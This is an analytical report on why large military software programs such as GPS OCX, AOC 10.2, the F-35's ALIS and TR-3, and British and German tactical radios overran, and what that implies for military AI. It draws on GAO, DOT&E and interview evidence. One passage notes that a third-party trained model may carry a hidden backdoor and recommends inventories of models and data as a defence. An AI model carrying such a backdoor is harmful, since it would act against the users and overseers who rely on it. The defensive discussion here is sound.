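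This is the best comparison in any of these cases, because both efforts served the same satellites and the same users in the same years. It favors small steps, but not conclusively, because a different company upgraded the old system, which already worked, and that company had far fewer new requirements to meet. The Space Force now wants the old system to do what OCX was supposed to do, which will be a harder test. DefenseScoop's *Space Systems Command eyes mid-2028 for GPS sustainment upgrade contract* (2026) describes a planned contract under which one supplier would both maintain the system and continuously develop it.

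### AOC 10.2 and Kessel Run

An air operations center is a headquarters whose staff decide which aircraft fly where, what they strike and where they refuel. In the early 2010s, US centers ran on dozens of applications that worked together poorly. The Air Force hired Northrop Grumman to combine them in a new version, AOC 10.2, which it planned to field only after the whole system had been developed and tested. The estimated development cost rose from $374 million to $745 million, and delivery slipped by about three years. The Air Force ended the contract in July 2017, with no version of AOC 10.2 in service.

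By then the Air Force had an alternative. In 2016 members of the Defense Innovation Board visited the center at Al Udeid in Qatar, where staff planned aerial refueling by hand on a whiteboard and had to rework the plan whenever a mission changed. Air Force programmers and engineers from the software company Pivotal built a planning tool with these staff and had it in use within about four months. The staff adopted the tool, which they had not done with AOC 10.2. By the sponsors' own estimate, better plans saved more than $200,000 a day in fuel.

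In 2017 the Air Force set up Kessel Run in Boston to work this way on the rest of the center's software. Kessel Run is a software factory, where developers, users and managers build and release software continuously with shared tools and staff. It received one of the Pentagon's first continuous authorities to operate.

Replacing a whole command system was much harder than building the refueling tool, which replaced a whiteboard and solved one problem for a few people in one room. In an air campaign, the tools for targeting, refueling and airspace have to share data and keep working together, and commands in other regions do things differently. Kessel Run's first suite of tools designed to do this reached Al Udeid in 2021, four years after AOC 10.2 ended, and the old command software stayed in use elsewhere. Several of the founders had left by then, and one of the planning tools crashed under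 the load of the Kabul airlift that August.

Kessel Run did better than AOC 10.2 at getting working software to users, but the comparison is unfair to AOC 10.2. Kessel Run began with an easy problem of its own choosing, while Northrop Grumman had to deliver all of AOC 10.2. Once Kessel Run took on the whole air operations center, it faced the same integration problem and needed years to make progress.

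### The F-35's logistics system and new computers

The F-35 fighter has had software trouble on the ground and in the air. On the ground, maintainers use the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), built by Lockheed Martin. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Pentagon Report*, ALIS is meant to track data on the jets, predict which parts they will need and report each jet's condition to maintainers. The military planned to manage the whole fleet with it, and in 2016 GAO reported an estimated lifetime cost of about $16.7 billion.

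In practice, the electronic records for parts were often missing or wrong, and a jet with a faulty record might be grounded even if nothing was wrong with the jet itself. Maintainers kept their own records and entered data by hand. GAO reported in 2020 that one Air Force unit estimated it spent more than 45,000 hours a year on such workarounds, roughly the full-time work of 25 people.

In January 2020 the Pentagon said it would replace ALIS with a cloud-based system, the Operational Data Integrated Network (ODIN), by the end of 2022. Kessel Run programmers had already tried to write better applications for ALIS, but the government had never obtained all the source code and technical data it needed to maintain the system without Lockheed. *Assessment of Post-IOT&E F-35 Block 4 Operational Testing*, a later report from the Pentagon's independent test office (DOT&E), found that new ODIN hardware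 was reaching bases but still running ALIS software. DOT&E's fiscal 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*, still treated the move of ALIS software to ODIN as unfinished.

The F-35's onboard software problems came from Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), an upgrade to the jet's main computers, memory and cockpit displays. Lockheed had to move the existing software onto the new computers before adding new functions, so the first TR-3 software was supposed to do only what the older TR-2 jets already did. It was originally due in April 2023, according to Defense One (2025). The software was so unstable that the Pentagon stopped accepting new jets from July 2023 to July 2024. The Aviationist's *DOT&E Says No Combat-Capable TR-3-Configured F-35s Were Delivered in FY2025* (2026) reports that up to 110 aircraft went into storage.

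The factory kept building jets, so the Pentagon had to choose, and it accepted jets with unfinished software rather than store more of them. Lockheed produced a shortened version of the software by turning off some combat functions that older jets already had. *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause* (Losey, 2024) reports that the Pentagon withheld $5 million per jet until the new aircraft could fly in combat. Other payments gave Lockheed less reason to hurry. GAO found that Lockheed could still earn part of its incentive fee for on-time F-35 delivery when a jet was up to 60 days late.

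By the end of September 2025, the US services had received 158 F-35s with the TR-3 upgrade, about a fifth of all the F-35s delivered to them, and DOT&E judged that none was ready for combat. Lockheed, however, said in June 2025 that its work on the upgrade was complete, though Defense One (2025) reported that one part still needed government approval. Lockheed Martin's *F-35 Breaks Delivery Record, Continues Combat Success in 2025* (2026) also listed the completion of TR-3 among the year's achievements. Lockheed may have meant that the software was finished and stable, but combat readiness, the standard DOT&E applied, matters more to pilots.

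The older jets suffered as well. DOT&E compared three successive versions of their software:

| | 30R06 | 30R07 | 30R08 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test versions planned | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Test versions needed | 7 | 8 | At least 13 |
| First test flight to release | 13 months | 13 months | More than 45 months |
| All planned functions delivered | Yes | No | No |

Most of the development test jets had already received the new computers, so few were left to test software for the old ones. In fiscal 2025 operational testers wrote 17 deficiency reports on 30R08, many of them about functions that had worked in earlier versions. Engineers call such failures regressions and normally catch them by rerunning old tests on every new version. DOT&E concluded that the program had not done enough of this retesting.

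TR-3 is also the foundation for Block 4, a large set of new weapons, sensors and electronic warfare functions. Defense-Aerospace's *Pentagon Narrows F-35 Upgrades to Stabilize Schedule as Costs and Shortages Rise* says the 2018 plan was to deliver 66 new capabilities by 2026, and the cost estimate rose from $10.6 billion to $16.5 billion by 2021. Managers have since dropped some capabilities and now aim for 2031. GAO's *F-35 Joint Strike Fighter* (2025) puts Block 4 more than $6 billion over its original cost estimate and at least five years late.

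Military Times' *Only 1 in 4 F-35s is fully mission capable, GAO finds* (2026) reports that Air Force officials blamed part of the fall in fleet readiness on new jets that could not perform their missions because of software delays. Scarce parts and corrosion also contributed. In June 2026 a Navy depot finished converting its first older F-35Bs to TR-3, according to Satam (2026) in *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*. In October the Pentagon and Lockheed announced a ten-year framework for at least 850 more US jets, but it is not yet a contract and needs approval from Congress, according to Satam (2026) in *Pentagon, Lockheed Martin Reach 10-Year Framework Agreement for 850 F-35s*.

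The F-35 has nevertheless performed well in combat. Ceder (2026), in *F-35 proved combat readiness during Middle East deployments, Air Force officials say*, quotes officers who praised its record in the strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026. They also said that new weapons for the jet, which normally take months or years to approve, were approved much faster during the war. These officers have an obvious interest in the aircraft, and the F-35s in the 2025 strikes must have had the older computers, because the US had no combat-ready TR-3 jets. Still, a program can handle software badly for years and produce a very useful weapon. OCX produced nothing comparable, so the two failures had very different military consequences.

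### Army radios in Britain and Germany

The British Army's Bowman program was meant to replace its analog radios with a secure digital network for voice and data. The Ministry of Defence originally planned to introduce it in 1995. After years of delay, the ministry dropped the companies it had been negotiating with, signed a new contract in 2001, and brought Bowman into service in 2004. In *Delivering digital tactical communications through the Bowman CIP programme* (2006), Britain's National Audit Office put the cost at about £2.4 billion and found that the ministry had accepted the first version with significant shortcomings.

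Much of the trouble came from fitting the equipment into more than 15,000 vehicles. After decades of repairs and modifications, supposedly identical vehicles differed from each other, so installers could not use a single design. The ministry didn't know its fleet well enough to write an accurate contract.

In 2017 the ministry gave General Dynamics, which had supplied Bowman, a contract of about £330 million to begin moving to Morpheus, a more open successor that other companies could also upgrade. It ended the contract in December 2023 without a usable system, and Bowman will have to last into the 2030s. Opening a closed system to competitors was against General Dynamics' commercial interest, although the work was also technically hard.

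Germany had the same problem with vehicles. In December 2022 its defense ministry ordered digital radios worth more than €1 billion, and in 2023 the German press reported that nobody had properly arranged to install them. Many vehicles needed new mountings and more electrical power. According to later press reports, soldiers in 2025 trials found the software too complicated. Press accounts are weaker evidence than an audit, but the ministry did have to sign a separate integration contract two years after the first order.

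### What the programs had in common

Judging from these accounts, the usual explanations fit some programs much better than others:

| Program | Fixed requirements | Late integration | Weak government oversight | Supplier lock-in | Changing hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCX | Partly | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| AOC 10.2 | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | No |
| ALIS | Unclear | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
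| TR-3 | Partly | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Yes |
| Bowman | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Every program in the table integrated its parts late. Developers finished large parts before anyone had made them work together in realistic conditions, and the worst problems appeared only during integration. Raytheon, for example, could pass years of factory tests because those tests left out the rest of GPS.

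Fixed requirements are a less straightforward explanation than reformers suggest. In 2015 GAO criticized OCX because its requirements kept changing, and recommended settling requirements and design before coding. In 2026 it criticized the program for working to fixed requirements. Both criticisms can be right, because constant changes to the details disrupted the work, but nobody could drop anything from the list of requirements. When GAO asked in 2026 about defining a minimum useful version, program officials said this would be going backward.

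Government oversight failed in two ways. The officials responsible for OCX lacked technical skill and took more than two years to learn that Raytheon wasn't checking its open-source code. The department also had independent reviewers who predicted the delays fairly well, but their advice was not binding. Hiring more engineers would help with the first problem but would do little about the second, in which the department received accurate warnings and still reported a more optimistic outlook.

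Supplier lock-in limits the Pentagon's options when a program goes wrong. The Space Force could cancel OCX because another company maintained a working alternative. The Pentagon has no other source of F-35s and lacks the rights to run ALIS without Lockheed, so it has had to keep negotiating with the company. The jet's tight integration also makes a bad supplier harder to replace.

### How unusual these failures are

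Large civilian software projects overrun too. In *Why Your IT Project May Be Riskier Than You Think*, Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2011) studied 1,471 IT projects and found an average cost overrun of 27 percent. One in six projects overran by an average of 200 percent. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's *How Big Things Get Done* (2023) uses a larger database, in which the average IT overrun was 73 percent. In that database, 18 percent of projects overran by at least 50 percent, and their average overrun was 447 percent. Since 0.18 × 447 is about 80, which is more than 73, the remaining projects must have been slightly under budget on average.

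Compared with these figures, the military programs' cost overruns are large but not extraordinary. OCX overran by at least 79 percent, AOC 10.2 by 99 percent before its cancellation, and Block 4 by 56 percent between 2018 and 2021. These overruns place all three programs in the worst fifth of IT projects, but well below that group's average. The comparison is rough because the military figures are not all adjusted for inflation and most of the civilian projects were much smaller. Cost may also be the wrong measure, since OCX stands out for taking 16 years from contract to cancellation and delivering so little.

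Hardware programs fail for some of the same reasons. GAO's 2026 list of wasteful programs includes the Constellation frigate. The Navy ordered six of the ships before completing the basic design, then stopped work on four. The Air Force made the same mistake with OCX when it hired Raytheon before the preliminary design. Because the Pentagon also makes this mistake with ships, weak software capacity cannot fully explain it.

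Studying only failures also makes it impossible to tell how much a cause matters. Suppose that one program in five fails, and that 80 percent of failed programs integrated late. If only 20 percent of successful programs integrated late, a program that does so has a 50 percent chance of failing. If 80 percent of successful programs did too, the chance is 20 percent, the same as for any program, so late integration doesn't help predict failure. These cases show only how common late integration was among failures. The engineering reasons for integrating early are strong, since faults cost more to fix later, but the cases alone don't prove that it helps.

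Programs that use iterative development have also had problems. Raytheon used it on OCX from the beginning, and the program still described its approach as DevSecOps in 2026. The F-35's 30R08 software went through nearly four years of repeated testing and fixing. Next Gen OPIR GEO, a missile warning satellite program, reports using Agile and DevSecOps, but its payload subcontractor has overrun by about $340 million, partly because of complex software. At one point the subcontractor's testing staff worked around the clock.

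These programs kept the short cycles but lacked the early feedback from users that makes them useful. OCX deferred its hard problems from one iteration to the next, and no operator depended on the result until the end. By contrast, the refueling planners at Al Udeid used their tool within months and could say what was wrong with it. This explanation risks being circular, because a defender of iterative development can always say that a failed program was not truly iterative. An analyst can avoid that by checking, before the outcome is known, whether each release went to real users.

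### Which causes would hold back an AI system

Late integration would probably do the most damage. A target recognition model can score well on stored images and then fail when it receives live video in the wrong format, or when its output reaches the weapon operator too late. Developers can find such faults only by connecting the model to the real sensors and networks, which programs often get access to last. AI coding tools could clear a backlog of defects much faster than Raytheon's staff did, but they can't find faults in connections that nobody has tested.

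A fixed list of requirements would harm an AI system more than it harmed OCX. A specification written in 2010 for tracking satellites may still be mostly right in 2026, because the physics of orbits hasn't changed, but a specification for a language model written even two years ago would describe an obsolete system.

Supplier lock-in would affect a military's AI through data as well as code. Pilots sometimes have to restart an F-35's mission systems in flight. DOT&E found that ALIS can't record these restarts automatically and that pilots often don't report them. An AI system trained on those records to predict breakdowns would overestimate the jets' reliability. A military that can't change its logistics software can't easily correct the records, however good its model is.

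Weak oversight would be at least as serious, because officials who missed unscanned open-source code would find it even harder to judge where a model's training data came from. Retraining can also cause regressions like those in 30R08, since a model that improves on one kind of image may get worse on another. To catch them, someone has to keep the old tests and rerun them on every version, as with ordinary software.

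Hardware changes would hold back some AI systems but barely affect others. A planning assistant in a data center can move to new computers with little trouble, but an AI system aboard a fighter depends on the aircraft's computers. The F-35 case suggests that installing better ones can take years, even when the first software for them is meant to add no new capabilities.

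## Audits, staffing records and surveys of defense departments

Judging how common problems like those of OCX and the F-35 are requires records that cover many programs. The United States publishes many such records, partly because federal law requires GAO to assess the Pentagon's most expensive weapons every year. They cover purchasing and staffing in detail. There is less evidence on culture, and it comes mostly from interviews and from people's accounts of organizations they served in.

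### What the costliest programs report

GAO's July 2026 assessment covers 104 programs that the department expects to cost more than $2.4 trillion in total. Of these, 75 are established major programs, 23 use the middle tier of acquisition (a faster route for prototypes and equipment that should take no more than five years to finish), and six have not formally begun. GAO took costs and dates mainly from the department's reporting. For software methods and staffing, it sent a questionnaire to 72 programs and followed up by reviewing documents and conducting interviews.

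GAO reports that major programs take more than 12 years on average to get from their start to a first usable capability. The 43 programs that had already delivered took 11 years on average, and 17 that had not yet delivered were expected to take about 12 years and five months. The average for all 60 is about 11.4 years, so the 12-year figure seems to describe the programs still in progress. But planned dates tend to slip, and the calculation leaves out 15 programs whose dates are missing or secret. GAO expects the average to rise.

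These figures are weak evidence about software. The portfolio includes submarines and an aircraft carrier, which would take years to build even if their software were ready on the first day. The middle tier's record is more relevant, because it shows how programs fare when the department offers them faster rules. Between 2018 and 2025, 18 of 40 programs entered the middle tier with immature technology. The project to put new engines on the B-52 bomber started in the middle tier, but faster rules could not make the engines ready, and it now expects to deliver a first capability 14 years after it began. The F-15EX fighter entered with mature technology, and the faster rules helped it reach full-rate production within five years.

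Fifty-one programs told GAO that they use Agile, DevSecOps or the closely related DevOps, down from 55 a year earlier. The drop may mean little because some programs left the review between the two years and others joined. Three programs reported using the Software Acquisition Pathway, up from none the year before. One is the XM30, an Army infantry fighting vehicle, which uses the pathway for additional features while its built-in software stays on a different pathway. The other two are a ground system for missile-warning satellites and a set of military GPS receivers. Both moved to the Software Acquisition Pathway after their five years on the middle-tier pathway ran out, and both still had operational software to deliver.

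Only three of the largest weapon programs have chosen the pathway, and managers of the largest programs have the most hardware to worry about. The count does not cover the whole department. GAO leaves programs on the pathway out of its main cost and schedule analysis, and it assesses IT programs in a separate report.

The remaining 48 programs use iterative methods under rules that generally don't account for those methods. GAO recommended in 2023 that the department fix this, but the department had not acted by 2026. One effect appears at the Space Development Agency, which is launching a network of communications satellites. Its officials said they don't hold annual software reviews because they don't plan to use the pathway that requires them. The agency also doesn't track software costs separately for its second batch of satellites.

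Fewer than half of the programs that report modern methods use a software factory, although the number rose during the year. The Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon on technology, treated the factory as the foundation for its other software recommendations in 2018. GAO also asked about several related practices:

| Practice | Programs that reported doing it or planning to |
|---|---|
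| Collecting feedback from users | 45 of 48 |
| Modular design with open interfaces | 29 of 42 |
| A minimum useful version that meets GAO's full definition | 16 of 48 |
| Formal agreements with users | 13 of 48 |
| A digital twin (a virtual copy of the system, updated with live data) | 4 of 48 |
| Recommended cybersecurity assessments before leaving the middle tier | 4 of 19 |

The modularity figure is the most encouraging for AI, because models are easier to replace in modular systems. The cybersecurity figure is the most worrying, because fixing security problems late is expensive.

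Nearly every program says it listens to users, but only about a quarter have, or plan to have, an agreement that commits those users' time. This gap is a reason to be cautious about self-reported practices in general. "Feedback" might mean a user working beside the developers every week or one round of comments after a test. Programs can still use feedback without an agreement. One weather satellite program had none during development, but it used feedback from tests of its first satellite to improve that satellite in orbit and update the firmware of the second. The same program described its software method as Agile, waterfall and incremental, so the label alone is weak evidence of how a program develops software.

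It is also uncertain how well GAO's checklist predicts results. GAO drew the practices from 14 leading companies chosen for their success. Without unsuccessful companies for comparison, nobody can tell which practices contributed to that success, and studying only failed programs has the same problem. The communications satellites score badly on the checklist, with no minimum useful version or digital twin in GAO's sense, yet 42 of them reached orbit in the autumn of 2025, one year late. OCX reported using DevSecOps but never took over operation of the GPS constellation. Two programs can't discredit the checklist, but a program's score should not be used as a measure of whether its software works, let alone how it performs in combat.

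### The reforms of 2025 and 2026

In a March 2025 memo, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth made the Software Acquisition Pathway the preferred route and conceded that the department had struggled to move from a hardware-centered approach to a software-centered one. GAO's software data run to January 2026, ten months later. That is enough time for a program to choose a new pathway, but hardly enough for a large one to renegotiate its contracts. The rise from zero to three programs is therefore a poor test of the memo's effect, and two of the three had another reason to move.

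Under the Acquisition Transformation Strategy of November 2025, senior officials will manage portfolios of related systems instead of one program at a time, and the department will consider users' opinions when it judges suppliers' proposals. The strategy also raises the possibility of a new pathway that would deliver a complete chain, from sensor to weapon, within 24 months of a commander's request. Congress put related changes into law that December, including a requirement that the department check its purchases directly with users.

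Steckler sees risks in the reorganization. The department has abolished its slow joint process for approving requirements, but companies and buyers also learned from that process what the military needed. The new portfolio offices combine jobs that separate teams used to do, such as contracting, airworthiness and cybersecurity. Central control does not guarantee speed either, as shown by the F-35 program, which a single office has run for three services since 2001.

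Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for an "AI-first" force and for redesigning how the military works, rather than adding AI to existing routines. This order is the furthest from what GAO measured. GAO found that only 13 of 48 large programs have or plan formal agreements with users, so the department is far from being able to redesign those users' work around AI.

Steckler cites an Army study of acquisition reform from 1960 to 2009, subtitled *An Elusive Goal*, which found that successive reviews had reached much the same conclusions and produced only minor improvements. The current reforms may have a better chance because Congress and the department agree on more than usual. GAO's next assessments should show whether programs are signing user agreements and moving their software to the pathway, but it will take longer to learn whether they also deliver sooner.

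### Whether the software pathway suits AI

The pathway might still be unsuitable for AI even if every program adopted it. Lugo and Davis found with their two imaginary programs that its guidance is much patchier for AI than for ordinary software, partly because there is so much of it. They list 20 documents that a team may need to plan and run a software program, including separate regulations for the different services. The pathway's own instruction dates from October 2020, before large language models were in wide use, and most of the material on AI is in five supplementary documents.

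Lugo and Davis checked the guidance against eight ways AI differs from ordinary software. Some are familiar, such as drift and the need for labeled data. Others arise when a team builds on somebody else's trained model, which may contain a hidden backdoor, and the team may not know what data went into it. The team therefore needs an inventory of models and data sets, like the lists of components that programs already keep for code.

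Lugo and Davis recommend adding an AI branch to the existing pathway and changing the documents that programs already must write. That seems better than a separate AI pathway, which would force every program with a mixed system to choose between two sets of rules. But the document changes could lengthen the paperwork that the existing pathway was supposed to shorten. They describe the rules as of November 2025, before the AI strategy.

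More programs will soon face the problem. The department requested about $1.8 billion for AI in fiscal 2025 and $13.4 billion for AI and autonomy in fiscal 2026. The second figure equals about a fifth of the department's IT budget, but it includes drones and uncrewed vessels, so it isn't comparable to the first. Later buyers could learn from this spending if programs record their experience. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) recommends that federal agencies collect the lessons of their AI purchases and apply them to the next ones.

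Better guidance won't help a team whose data are unusable. In 2024 the manager of Project Linchpin, an Army program to supply trusted AI, said the Army's data were unlabeled and "spread out all over the place." The technology chief of a Navy AI task force said the Navy captures only a tiny part of the data its warships produce (both quoted by Steckler). Neither offered a measurement, and officials who want money for data work have a reason to describe the data as bad, but these are also the people who would have to train models on the data.

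### A workforce nobody has counted

The Pentagon usually counts a group of specialists by writing a standard definition of the group and adding a code to each member's personnel record. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) found that the department had not finished doing this for AI staff and recommended that the department's AI chief assign someone to complete the work. In August 2024 the department promised new guidance that would establish AI officers in its branches and help identify AI staff. GAO still lists the recommendation as open.

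It is hard to say who belongs in an AI workforce. An engineer who trains models clearly does. An intelligence analyst who spends one day a week correcting a model's labels might, and so might a contracting officer who buys only AI. Without an agreed definition, any figure for the size of the workforce is a guess. The department also can't reliably compare its AI specialists' pay with what companies offer them, calculate how quickly they leave, or say how many left in 2025, when it cut its civilian staff.

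From January to June 2025, the department approved deferred resignation for more than 48,000 employees, or 6.3 percent of the workforce. Under this scheme, people agreed to leave and stayed on paid leave until their departure date. By one count, civilian staff fell 9.9 percent over the whole year, while Steckler puts the loss at roughly 8 percent.

GAO asked 48 programs about their acquisition staff, and 40 reported problems. Thirty-seven had lost military, civilian or contractor staff, and 33 had trouble hiring or keeping people. One program office lost 38 percent of its core staff in a year and replaced a third of them, a net loss of about 25 percent. Another lost its most experienced staff and its junior staff at the same time.

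One program estimated that it takes eight months to a year to replace a staff member with someone from outside government, including the time to get a security clearance and train the new hire enough to be useful. Twenty-five programs said the department's hiring freeze made recruitment harder, and nine cited the expertise the work requires, a problem that will remain after the freeze ends.

Making the cuts voluntary may have made matters worse for software. Employees with the best offers elsewhere have the most reason to leave, and they would often include programmers and data scientists. This is a plausible guess, because neither the resignation totals nor GAO's answers cover software staff separately.

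The staff losses haven't yet measurably reduced output, though twelve programs reported heavier workloads and seven reported losing valuable knowledge. In one office that lost seven civilians, the remaining staff worked through weekends to keep the program on schedule, so the schedule doesn't show the effect of the losses. Any damage may appear only when the tired staff leave or when a problem comes up that only a departed colleague understood.

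### The department's case for a smaller staff

Pentagon officials argue that AI can take over much of the routine work. Emil Michael, the department's technology chief, told Fortune (2026) that AI had greatly shortened the time needed to write the reports that Congress requires. The number of these reports rose from 500 in 2000 to about 1,400 in 2020, so the savings could be considerable. Michael's claim would be more useful if it included the number of hours saved. Other program office work is harder to hand over to AI, such as deciding whether a contractor's explanation for a delay is true.

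Officials also say they have simplified the organization. The Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which leads AI work across the department, used to report directly to the deputy secretary. In 2025 the department placed it under the technology chief, and some analysts warned that this would sideline it. Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) quotes Andrew Mapes, a senior CDAO official, as saying the change had let the office move much more quickly. Mapes works for the office, so his claim needs support from data on delivery times.

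The CDAO also closed its technology directorate. DefenseScoop's *Pentagon’s AI office eliminates CTO directorate in pursuit of ‘efficiencies’* cites budget papers that attributed the decision to inefficiencies found in reviews. It was unclear where the directorate's people and projects went. If they moved to teams that build software, the office may have lost only a layer of management.

In its acquisition strategy, the department promises to hire, train and keep skilled specialists and experienced military users, and to leave leaders in important posts long enough to make a difference. This promise conflicted with the hiring freeze at the program offices. The plan's success will depend on how many software staff the department hires once it can, and the department will need to define its software workforce to measure that.

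### Fewer people to check the results

DOT&E, which oversees realistic tests of weapons and judged the upgraded F-35s unready for combat, took a much deeper cut than the rest of the department. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its authorized civilian posts by 76 percent, from 126 to 30, and to end contractor support within seven days, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*. Staffing later partly recovered.

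GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) describes the effects. Officers who assess weapons told GAO that they had received more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. A halted support contract also disrupted their access to test data for about two months. DOT&E had 173 weapon programs on its oversight list in 2025, an average of about 1.4 for each of the 126 civilian posts and nearly six for each of the 30. These ratios are rough because they leave out military staff and count administrators as if they assessed weapons.

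Hegseth's memo projected savings of $300 million a year and a more efficient force, and GAO agrees that the changes streamlined some processes. One can reasonably argue that testing takes too long. Steckler describes the MQ-8C Fire Scout, an uncrewed Navy helicopter that first flew about a year after its 2012 contract but was not cleared for operations until 2019. A series of accidents in 2020 grounded the fleet for months, and the Navy decided in 2024 to give it up. A critic of testing could say that six years of assessments failed to prevent the accidents, but the testers may have been right to hesitate over a troubled aircraft.

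The savings are small beside the costs of the weapons. OCX alone exceeded its original estimate by about nine years of these savings, though a fully staffed test office did not prevent that. The stronger objection to the cuts is that weapons could reach troops with shortcomings that nobody had documented. DOT&E's officers warned of this risk, and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) also stressed it. If assessors examine fewer weapons, or examine them less closely, reported faults may fall while actual faults rise, which could make the reforms seem more successful than they were.

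AI systems may be especially exposed, because testing them takes statistical skill and has to continue after each update. DOT&E's officers also worried that the services could use the middle tier of acquisition to avoid some operational tests. Use of that route is growing, and a program office in a hurry would have a motive to avoid tests.

Even fewer staff oversee the responsible use of AI. By February 2026 their office had filled three of its 10 authorized posts (Oliverio, 2026, *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions*). That month the department reported 378 uses of AI, according to GAO's October 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence*. GAO recommended that the CDAO address the staffing gap and settle how often its forum on responsible AI should meet and who is responsible for what.

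Three people can't closely examine 378 systems on their own, but the services and agencies that run the systems also have reviewers, and the authorized number of 10 was a judgment about what the work needed. The vacancy count therefore can't show that any particular system is unsafe or ineffective. It does suggest that the department has put little effort into responsible AI, even though the stated purpose of its policy is to get systems adopted faster by making them trustworthy. The warship captain who put off an AI update during the fighting with the Houthis is the kind of user the department would need to persuade.

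### Interviews on risk and promotion

Posts are easier to count in a questionnaire than attitudes, so the evidence that military culture impedes software comes mainly from individuals' accounts. Steckler, who served as an Army aviation officer, interviewed officials, officers, company executives and academics. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first ran the Pentagon's joint AI center, told Steckler that culture underlies everything else in adopting new technology. Interviews like these can explain how a decision came about, but the interviewees are not a random sample, and asking them about barriers will prompt them to name some.

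Steckler's main complaint about promotion is that it rewards officers more for avoiding failure than for unexpected success. An officer who tries a new system and fails has the failure on record, but if the system succeeds, the benefits may arrive after the officer has moved to another post. The Pentagon's leaders now call for more experimentation, but those calls do not change what promotion boards look for.

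The Replicator program shows how a preference for familiar products can persist despite an order to innovate. In 2023 the department promised thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years, but by August 2025 it had delivered hundreds. Most were Switchblades, small attack drones that cost about $100,000 each, while most expendable drones in Ukraine cost less than $1,000. Two officials who worked on Replicator told Steckler that it depended on the services for funding, and that the services insisted on their existing contracts. A committee of the services chose the drones, and some of the officers who made the decisions may have lacked the necessary technical knowledge. Two offices then managed the Switchblade, one for the aircraft and the other for the munition.

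Two interviews are a small sample, and people who worked on a disappointing program have good reason to blame procedures. Steckler also blames weak American manufacturing, which would have limited Replicator even under perfect rules. The most useful detail for software capacity is who chose the drones. A committee that lacks technical knowledge can judge a drone's range and warhead from a brochure, but will find it much harder to judge whether the drone's software can cope with jamming, which the Switchblade had already struggled with in Ukraine.

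Members of Congress, like officers, can be attached to existing platforms. The Air Force has tried for more than a decade to retire the Global Hawk surveillance drone and spend the money on something better suited to electronic warfare, but congressional committees have repeatedly stopped it. Lawmakers from both parties also defended the troubled Littoral Combat Ship because it supported thousands of jobs. When Shanahan asked a House subcommittee to fund the AI center, which needed room to experiment, the members wanted every line of the request explained. Shanahan left feeling "punched in the face for 30 minutes." In these cases the pressure came from outside the military, so a change in military culture would not remove it.

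The Army can also be slow when no technology is involved. It began work on a new fitness test in 2013, tried out a six-event version in 2017, made it official in 2022, and replaced it with another version in 2025. That 12-year span is about the average GAO reports for a major weapon. The test involved no software integration or prime contractor, so at least some of the military's slowness must have other causes.

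### The Apache and the Shadow

Steckler's fullest example is the Army's attempt to make drones and Apache attack helicopters fight together. The effort began well in Iraq in 2006 with Task Force ODIN, which paired drones with Apaches and gave each job to the aircraft that suited it. Some drones watched an area continuously, some carried weapons, and some relayed radio messages between units that were out of range of each other. The task force kept upgrading its hardware and software as it learned. The brigade commander's estimate of the gain implies that failures fell from one mission in five to as few as one in 20, though this depends on what counted as success.

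The Army tried again in 2014 mainly because it was retiring the OH-58 scout helicopter and needed a stopgap. It put Shadow drones under the same command as its Apaches. The Shadow was familiar, and its manufacturer had designed it so that an Apache pilot could take control of it. The drone was meant to look ahead for the helicopter and mark targets so that the Apache could fire from behind cover. An officer in the first squadron to deploy this way wanted the Shadow's operators to adopt a "gun pilot mentality."

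The pairing worked badly. The Shadow was slow to launch and limited by the weather. Its controls were also poorly integrated with the cockpit, so pilots who were already busy had to look away from their own sensors to deal with faults in the link. Jim Lollar, a former Shadow operator, had seen the drone in both infantry and aviation units. Infantry brigades, which used it only to watch the ground, considered it a "valued asset," while aviation units thought it "just a liability."

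The program continued even after units began leaving their Shadows at home. Steckler says this happened because the Army promoted people who persisted and reported success, and gave junior leaders no good way to report that the idea wasn't working. In 2021 the Army named Steckler's own squadron its top aviation battalion, partly for its commitment to the pairing. In 2024, months after announcing that it would end the program, the Army was still publishing papers praising it. Steckler estimates that the program used hundreds of millions of dollars and millions of working hours.

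Senior officers also had a budget to protect. In 2016 the general who ran the Army's aviation center argued against buying more drones: "You get too big and you start taking away from manned platforms." The remark is a very clear statement of a preference for platforms, but budgets were tight at the time, and an Army that still needed helicopters could reasonably have made the same choice without that preference.

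A capable software team could have improved the drone's link to the cockpit and reduced the pilots' workload, but it could not have made an old airframe fly in bad weather. Regular feedback from users might have helped more. If the Army had asked its Apache crews every year from 2014 whether the Shadow was worth its cost, as the Software Acquisition Pathway requires for software, it would have had about ten chances to stop before 2025. The crews' judgments would have needed some authority, though, because people in a culture that rewards good news can also report good news on a form.

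Steckler flew in these units and knows which drones stayed in the hangar, whereas an auditor reading the Army's papers might have concluded that the program was a success. But Steckler is writing after the war in Ukraine proved the value of drones, and now argues for giving them a central role, which could bias the account. Other officers from the same squadrons might put more of the blame on the aircraft and less on the culture.

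The failure does not seem to have hurt the Army much in battle either. One company commander left the Shadows behind because the unit had "more reliable and lethal" surveillance aircraft available where it was going. The Army's enemies had no air force and did little jamming, so it could still get the surveillance it needed after wasting a decade on the wrong drone. The lost decade would have mattered more against an opponent that could shoot down or jam those better aircraft.

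## Accident investigations that trace failures to software development

The Army lost time and money on the Shadow program, but badly developed software can also kill people. Ding's *Machine Failing* argues that accidents blamed on crews can begin years earlier, when contractors write software without enough feedback from users. If so, the weak user feedback that GAO found in large programs is a safety problem as well as a cause of delay.

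### Three explanations of accidents

Ding calls this argument software development lifecycle theory. It holds that waterfall development leads to accidents in three ways.

One such failure is a confusing interface. John Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist, told Ding that an early control panel for the Patriot air defense system was so sensitive that an insect landing on it could change the settings. The Army fielded the panel anyway because it had already spent the money.

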